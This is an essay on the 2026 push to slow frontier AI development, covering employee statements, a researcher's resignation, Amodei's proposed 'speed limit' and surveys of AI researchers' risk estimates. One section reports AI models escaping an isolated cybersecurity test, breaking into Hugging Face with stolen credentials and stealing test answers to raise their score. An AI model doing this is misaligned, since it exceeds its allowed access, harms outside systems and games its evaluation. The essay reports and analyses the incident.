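SB 53 may also discourage ambitious promises. It requires a developer to follow its published framework but lets the developer choose most of the thresholds and safeguards, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, which allows it to set more ambitious goals elsewhere without making them enforceable. Neither California nor the European Union requires a company to give outsiders the same access as its employees,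 so Anthropic could still withdraw the access it voluntarily gives METR.

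## 2026: Employees and chief executives call for a slower pace

Safety frameworks and outside evaluators reveal more about what a company is building, but they don't limit how fast it builds. In 2026 researchers began to argue about the pace. In July, employees of rival companies asked for a way to slow down. In September a researcher gave up shares to leave the industry, and four days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress across the field. Meanwhile, the companies kept building stronger models.

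### What the employees asked for

In early June Anthropic published research on how much of its development work its own models were doing. The models already wrote the large majority of the code that went into its software. Anthropic thought that recursive self-improvement had not yet begun but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026). It favoured a pause only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped on the same terms. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

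On 28 July employees of both companies, and of Google and Meta, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society might need more time, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

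The signatories wanted the option of a pause, with a neutral party that could verify that every company had slowed, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Recursive self-improvement worries them because safety work takes time. Researchers currently train a model, test it, find some of its faults and try to correct them before building the next. If AI systems did most of the research, the next model might arrive before anyone understood the last one. A model might also pass an undetected fault on to the successor it helped design. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over this work to a system that was not clearly aligned, meaning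 it might not do what its developers intend.

The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google. Two years earlier, only 13 people had signed the "right to warn" letter, six of them anonymously. Many more people signed in 2026, but doing so was much less risky. The 2024 signatories had criticised their employers, while those of 2026 asked the government for help and could see their own managers' names on the list.

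### How large a share of the staff signed

The website counted 1,171 signatories in late July. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories one day after publication and more than 1,300 by September. The share of the companies' employees who signed is less clear.

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together employ more than 200,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI. Comparing the 1,171 signatures with all staff at the companies involved therefore gives a misleadingly low figure of less than 0.6%. A fairer comparison would count everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic but only the AI divisions of Google and Meta, though neither Google nor Meta regularly reports how many people work on its most capable models. About 12% of this combined group signed if it had 10,000 members, and about 6% if it had 20,000.

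Those two totals are assumptions, so the share is only a rough estimate. The signature count also includes people at smaller companies, such as John Schulman of Thinking Machines, which slightly inflates the share. But the companies employ lawyers and salespeople too, so the share among researchers was probably higher. The signatories were a substantial minority at most. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may never have considered signing.

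### When AI agents broke into other companies' systems

The employees published their statement soon after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on cybersecurity problems in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they stole the answers to the test.

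Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some testing while they added monitoring and safeguards.

In 2015 LeCun and Etzioni said that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy, and nobody could then point to a capable machine that had done harm in pursuit of a goal. The attack on Hugging Face was such a case. Nobody had asked the models to do it, and they did it to get a better score, much as Wiener's imaginary war machine won on points at the expense of the nation.

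The breach is weaker evidence for the worst predictions. The models were taking a hacking test, so they were already trying to break into something. They were looking for answers rather than trying to gain power, and an ordinary company caught them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for resilience over drastic restrictions, could cite Hugging Face's response as support.

Nolan reported that the breach appeared to have alarmed many researchers inside and outside the companies. The breach probably led some people to sign, though Anthropic had been raising the subject since June.

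OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and, by August, had paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI also said it would slow work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Some outside experts thought the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this in July. It began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

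### Coxon's resignation

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". He doubted that any company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company, but he thought researchers would need more powerful AI to make later systems safe. On the same day OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern".

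Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood this but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) gives the same account of his reasoning.

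Coxon complained that Anthropic's safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not accuse the company of faking that work. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected a company under pressure to race to start cutting corners. He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify going ahead.

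He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so gave up money, as Kokotajlo had been prepared to do at OpenAI in 2024. He said he was leaving the industry, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Even so, his resignation is much better evidence of conviction than a signature on a statement that his chief executive had also signed.

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Speaking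 for himself, he said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Marks also wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Michael I. Jordan, however, had claimed that this fear was common among the companies' young employees but not among researchers. Neither of them gave figures to support the claim.

Paul Christiano, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and others in 2016, also endorsed the warning. He saw a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano had long believed in the danger, but he now thought it could come sooner.

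The computer scientist Cal Newport was not persuaded, and Hubinger's reply shocked him more than the resignation did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That wrong prediction is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker one to dismiss Hubinger, who gave a probability over ten years.

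### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In an essay at the start of the year, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He gave the speed of progress since the summer as one reason.

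The breach at Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work alongside their employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.

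Altman and Musk agreed within hours. In the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, Isaac (2026) writes that Hassabis agreed too. Musk, who had been warning about AI since 2014, wrote that "Dario is right". He had a commercial reason to want the leading companies to slow down, because his own AI business was well behind Anthropic's. He also had reason to be polite to Anthropic, a major customer of his data centres.

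All four had worried about advanced AI for years, but this was the first time the heads of competing companies had agreed in public that they were all going too fast.

### The responses in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration did not want a slower pace. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not. He said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and that bills in Congress had largely stalled, though Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January 2027.

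The administration was unwilling to adopt a general limit, but it had already restricted particular models. That summer it had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

On 29 September Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and David Sacks, who advised him on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation.

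Bessent's argument depends on how China would respond, and there was little evidence of how it would. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline suggests that both governments worry about accidents, but it does not commit either to developing AI more slowly.

Some leading Chinese researchers had already gone further than Amodei. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. They don't speak for the Chinese government, which might see Amodei's combination of cooperation and export controls as a plan to keep China behind. The Council on Foreign Relations compared Anthropic's June proposal for a joint pause to an extremely complex form of arms control. Arms control requires each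 side to be able to check what the other is doing, and the July signatories had said the tools for this did not exist.

### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned his call into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology would bring great benefits, and he thought people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever ceased to believe this.

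The most original part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. If AI eventually made research so fast that a company could produce a new generation every 30 days, or about 12 a year, a 60-day wait would extend that to 90 days, or about four a year. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

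Anthropic would start with a voluntary 14-day wait, which on the same assumptions would allow about eight generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait might lengthen over time.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said there had been no security incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay risked nearly half of that lead.

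The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has warned about AI for years, thought the 14-day wait was almost worthless. After the September essay, he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become extremely dangerous, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

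Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. In October, LeCun had already rejected a slowdown.

### What the companies did in the same months

The calls and the companies' conduct alternated so quickly that it helps to set them side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Caution | Continued development |
|---|---|---|
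| August | OpenAI pauses part of its frontier development | OpenAI begins training a model more powerful than Astra (28 August) |
| 3 to 8 September | Pachocki warns against scaling at full speed; Coxon resigns | OpenAI releases Astra, announces an automated research intern and reveals a major mathematical proof by an unreleased model |
| 12 September | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis support a slower pace | |
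| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord; Altman says OpenAI will delay its stock market listing | OpenAI launches a range of more independent AI products and reportedly seeks at least $30 billion |
| November | Anthropic delays its next pretraining run and promises a 14-day wait | Anthropic sells shares to the public |

OpenAI's actions matched its statements least closely. Its pause covered only some projects, and it was training a stronger model before the end of August. Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was seeking private investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. While Altman was speaking at the product launch on 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

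Anthropic gave up more, delaying a model it could have started training and letting METR's staff into its offices. But it was also preparing for the stock market listing it completed in November. Its prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believed.

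Caution can also help a company hire. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new employees to mention that practice to the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in adopting it. He presents this "race to the top" as a way of spreading good behaviour.

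### Why they might have called for a slowdown

The most charitable explanation is that the people who called for a slower pace were frightened by what they saw. This fits Coxon, who lost money by leaving, and the timing, since the warnings multiplied after real systems had escaped from tests. It fits less well with a company that released a much stronger model three days before its chief scientist warned about going too fast.

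A sincere company might do this anyway if it faced a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would be worse off. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower, safer race. If only one slows down, it loses customers, staff and influence, and the other still builds the dangerous system, so both keep going.

If each side would slow down once the other did, they need only a reliable way to check on each other, which is roughly what the July signatories requested. They need a government that can punish cheating if each would instead take advantage of the other's restraint.

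The events of September were a partial test. After four of the industry's most powerful people said they wanted a slower pace, each had some reason to think the others might cooperate. Seventeen days later, their companies signed an accord that promised audits but did not limit the pace of development. The companies may have lacked the means to verify such a limit, and competition law makes agreements between rivals risky. The four may also have been less willing to slow down than their statements suggested. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down somewhat by itself, at least while it is ahead.

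A less flattering explanation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to benefit itself. Sacks argued along these lines in October, when he criticised a draft law, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies that can't afford large compliance departments. This objection to the threshold is reasonable, but legislators could meet much of it by exempting companies with low revenue, as California's SB 53 does for its main duties.

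The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit well with the theory that it wants regulation in order to burden small competitors with paperwork. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company trying to hold back small competitors should have welcomed those audits. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it simply wanted to avoid the burden itself, and makes Altman's support for a slower pace less convincing.

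Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. A slower race generally benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Investors did not seem to think that Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay and the 14-day wait, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter of 2 December, though other news could have affected the price.

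These motives can coexist in one company or one person. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine and still didn't want him to set the pace. But some future events would help to distinguish the motives. If Anthropic lost its lead and still delayed a model, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation for the delay. If OpenAI began to support compulsory audits, its warnings would be easier to believe. A working system for verifying a slowdown would test the collective-action explanation, because companies could no longer cite their rivals as a reason not to slow down.

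## What surveys of AI researchers show, 2016 to 2026

Most of the people who called for a slower pace in 2026 were well-known scientists, company leaders or employees of a few companies. Surveys are the main evidence of what AI researchers in general think. But the people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and a small change in a question's wording can change the answers a great deal, which is known as a framing effect.

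Etzioni asked AAAI's fellows his one question only once, in 2016, so his survey can't show whether attitudes changed. That requires asking similar people the same questions in different years. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has the longest series of such surveys. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey went to half the authors from the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey went to authors from five conferences and a journal.

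The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist one day, respondents divide 100% probability between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents also say how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with now.

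| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate (share of people contacted who answered) | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 47% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being possible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

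The median is the middle answer, so at least half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more. The 47% for safety research in 2016 is the sum of the 35% of respondents who chose "more" and the 12% who chose "much more" in the original paper's table. The figure is 48% in the text of that paper and 49% in later publications, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

The 2023 survey covered a wider group than the earlier ones, but this probably didn't produce a false trend, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

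AI Impacts also ran a 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The published series therefore ends in October 2023, before the 2026 calls for a slower pace and most of the company risk assessments.

### Why support for safety research rose but the estimated risk did not

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and just 167 people answered the one about safety research in 2016. The margin of error for a sample that size is about eight percentage points. Support rose by 21 points between 2016 and 2022, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

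The timing of the rise is more surprising, because nearly all of it came before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Support rose by only two points in the 14 months that included all of these events. The warnings from Hawking and Musk came before the first survey, so the series can't show whether they had any effect.

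The figures may understate the change, because respondents judged how much priority safety research should get "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Safety research was growing during these years, so researchers whose view of the right amount had not changed should have become more satisfied, but many more researchers wanted an increase.

People can want more safety research without thinking catastrophe has become more likely. They may instead have become more convinced that there is a real problem to work on. The surveys summarised an argument by Stuart Russell, a version of Wiener's old point that machines may take their instructions too literally. The share of respondents who gave this problem one of the top two ratings for importance rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, and the share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% to 57%.

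In 2016, 63% of the researchers surveyed said that working on Russell's problem was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Respondents to the later surveys rated this work more highly, but still not above other work.

Part of the explanation may also be the survey's broad definition of "safety research", which included any research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than at making AI more capable. Someone worried about mistakes in medical software could want more of it without thinking about extinction. In 2023, half the respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI systems, and this made no difference to their answers.

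Respondents also became less optimistic. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed the same.

That 5% median can stay the same while many individual answers move, because people tend to answer in round numbers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance and 48% gave it at least 10%. A year later, the share giving at least 10% had fallen to 38%, and the average had fallen from 14% to 9%. Ordinary researchers became slightly less pessimistic on this measure in the year that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement. They also expected human-level machines 13 years sooner than they had a year earlier.

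### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, a different team, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in September and October 2019 and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They received 524 responses, about 20% of the 2,652 invitations that Grace and colleagues count. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The question differed slightly from AI Impacts' version, so the lower figure may not mean that researchers became less worried in 2019 and more worried again by 2022.

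A strong majority of respondents already wanted safety research to have higher priority, which suggests that much of the rise in support had happened by 2019. A majority also thought that machine learning institutions should review research for possible harm before publication. The field was therefore not hostile to the idea when NeurIPS introduced impact statements and ethics review a few months later, whatever authors later thought of the details.

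The survey took place in 2019, a year after employees pushed Google out of Project Maven. Respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and many said they would refuse to take part if their employer took on such work. They objected much less to other military uses, particularly logistics. However, it is easier to say in a survey that you would refuse than to do it. Only a few researchers publicly resigned over Google's military work in 2026, but most of their colleagues had not been asked to build a weapon, so staying did not necessarily contradict the survey answers.

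*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, followed up with people who had answered the 2016 survey to see whether they had changed their minds. The date by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machines moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small enough that this could be random variation. The other surveys all compare different people. The field was much larger in 2023 than in 2016, so newcomers with different opinions could account for much of the rise in support for safety research.

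### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts has collected some of the best evidence against taking its numbers literally. In 2023 it asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are nearly the same question, since an occupation consists of tasks. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116.

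Forecasts also depend on whether a survey fixes the date or the probability. Some respondents estimated how likely human-level machines were within a given number of years, while others estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

The questions about extinction have a similar problem. In 2022 one group estimated the chance that AI would in any way cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median estimate was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. Many answers were close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, and the groups were small, at about 150 people each.

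Grace and colleagues describe a separate experiment on the general public that found a far larger effect. When people first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower. Nobody seems to have tried this on AI researchers. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents would change their answers as much, because many of them are used to working with probabilities and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or higher estimates.

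Researchers' forecasts of AI itself also give reason for caution. In 2016, they thought it would take about a century for AI to be able to fully automate an AI researcher's job. The median was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe and 124 among those who had studied in North America. In 2023, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Less than three years after that survey, OpenAI announced a major mathematical proof by one of its models.

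### Dietterich's objection

Tom Dietterich, who had signed the mild open letter of 2015 as president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked him to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He also doubted that respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for researchers who would do one.

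Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it asked about extinction without describing how that would happen, and that vague speculation drew attention away from more urgent problems. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that campaign on existential risk.

Grace replied that people needed to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She didn't think asking about it should exclude other subjects. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, half the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

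The survey's results answer part of Dietterich's objection. Respondents did have to assume that human-level machines would exist when they answered the question about good and bad outcomes, and some of the questions about how quickly technology would then improve. A researcher who thought there was a 50% chance of such machines, and a 5% chance of disaster if they arrived, would put the overall risk at 2.5%. But the direct questions about extinction didn't require this assumption, and the median answers were still 5% or 10%.

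His point about careful analysis is harder to answer. A respondent can type "5%" in a few seconds and isn't asked for the reasoning, so the number may be a considered estimate or a way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates but argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The surveys can support that conclusion even if the 5% forecast is badly wrong.

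### Who answers and who doesn't

About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate concern. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and paying each respondent $50 or the equivalent.

The survey was answered by 2,778 people, while another 492 opened it and left without answering anything, as Dietterich seems to have done. If all 492 had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, the median would have been only slightly below 5%. The thousands who never opened the survey are a larger source of uncertainty.

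AI Impacts checked a sample of these non-respondents against public records and found that people with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part. Margaret Mitchell, the former Google ethics researcher, had suspected this. She was invited but does not usually answer such emails, and she thought junior people had more time for them. Among respondents, however, seniority made little difference to how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was. This finding supports neither Michael I. Jordan, who linked fear of AI to young employees, nor Samuel Marks, who linked it to senior ones, although the survey covered the whole field, not just frontier AI companies.

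Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This is the strongest evidence that the 5% median doesn't merely reflect campaigners being more likely to respond.

Researchers in industry took part at only about 60% of the rate of other researchers. This gap matters more for the question of how attitudes have changed, because most of the people building the most capable models work in industry, and some of them no longer publish. Mitchell also noted that the survey left out ethics conferences such as FAccT, so it may miss many of the people who study societal implications full-time.

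### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) disliked the emphasis on predictions, so for *What are AI researchers worried about?* they asked researchers about their hopes and worries instead. They wrote to nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers in an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the final dataset has 4,260 responses from 92 countries. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

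There are two figures in circulation for this survey's response rate, because people leave a survey at different stages.

| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues give the first response rate, 7.6%. AI Impacts quotes the last, rounded to 4%, when it argues that its own 15% is much better. But AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question, and it excludes email addresses that didn't work. If it had included those addresses, as the UCL team did, it would have divided by 20,066 and got a rate of about 14%. The fairest comparison is therefore roughly 14% against 7.6%. The AI Impacts rate is still much higher, probably in part because it paid people and UCL didn't.

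A low response rate leaves more room for bias, though it doesn't prove that the answers are biased. The UCL team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions may not be typical. The team's sample also included people who only use AI in other sciences, and social scientists who study it. About three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

Among the UCL respondents, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public in a British government survey the year before. The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8%, jobs in 7.1% and existential risk in 3.4%.

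That last figure depends on how the team defined its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. An answer could belong to up to three categories, so the combined share for these three was between 4.0% and 8.4%. By comparison, four categories on how people use AI, such as misuse and overuse, covered nearly a quarter of the answers when the team combined them.

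The UCL survey also covered responsibility, which AI Impacts didn't ask about. Two-thirds of respondents thought that developers should be responsible for what their systems do in the world. NeurIPS authors, by contrast, had often left such problems to others. No earlier survey included the same question, so it isn't clear whether opinion has changed or whether people accept more responsibility in principle than for their own papers.

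### How a 5% risk fits with a 3% worry

The UCL researchers presented their result as a correction to the public debate. The headline of a summary by the team, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". O'Donovan and colleagues also wrote that AI Impacts had framed its survey "in ways that undermine the value of its findings". AI Impacts considers UCL's methods worse than its own in most relevant ways.

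The two results are compatible because one measures how likely people think an event is and the other measures which event comes to mind first. Suppose 100 researchers all see a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and an 80% chance that it will flood elections with false information. Asked for their single greatest worry, all 100 might name false information. The median estimate for extinction would then be 5%, even though none of them named it as their main worry.

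AI Impacts' own survey shows much the same pattern. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the other ten scenarios. 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

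The combination is still odd, because someone who literally believed there was a 5% chance that everyone dies might be expected to worry about little else. Perhaps respondents think the danger is too far off to worry about today, or are picturing something less final than extinction. AI Impacts accepts that the second explanation may be partly right, since some respondents described other kinds of disaster in their comments. Or respondents may accept the arguments without feeling alarmed, as Bengio did for years.

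The UCL headline went too far, since most researchers can consider extinction possible without ranking it first among their concerns. But newspaper reports of a 5% chance of extinction also suggested more alarm than most respondents seem to feel.

### What surveys in 2025 added

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three larger surveys, published in 2025, that left out questions about the probability of extinction. Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive. These results fit those of AI Impacts well, although the method was completely different and only 8% of the people invited took part.

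The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and compared their views with the public's. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. Support for regulation therefore extends well beyond the people who signed letters about extinction.

AAAI also surveyed its members, which its 2008–09 panel had not done. Of the 475 people who answered, 77% preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits rather than pursue human-level AI directly. But 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Many members may therefore have supported caution about a goal they considered distant, which is easier than accepting limits on work that is already succeeding.

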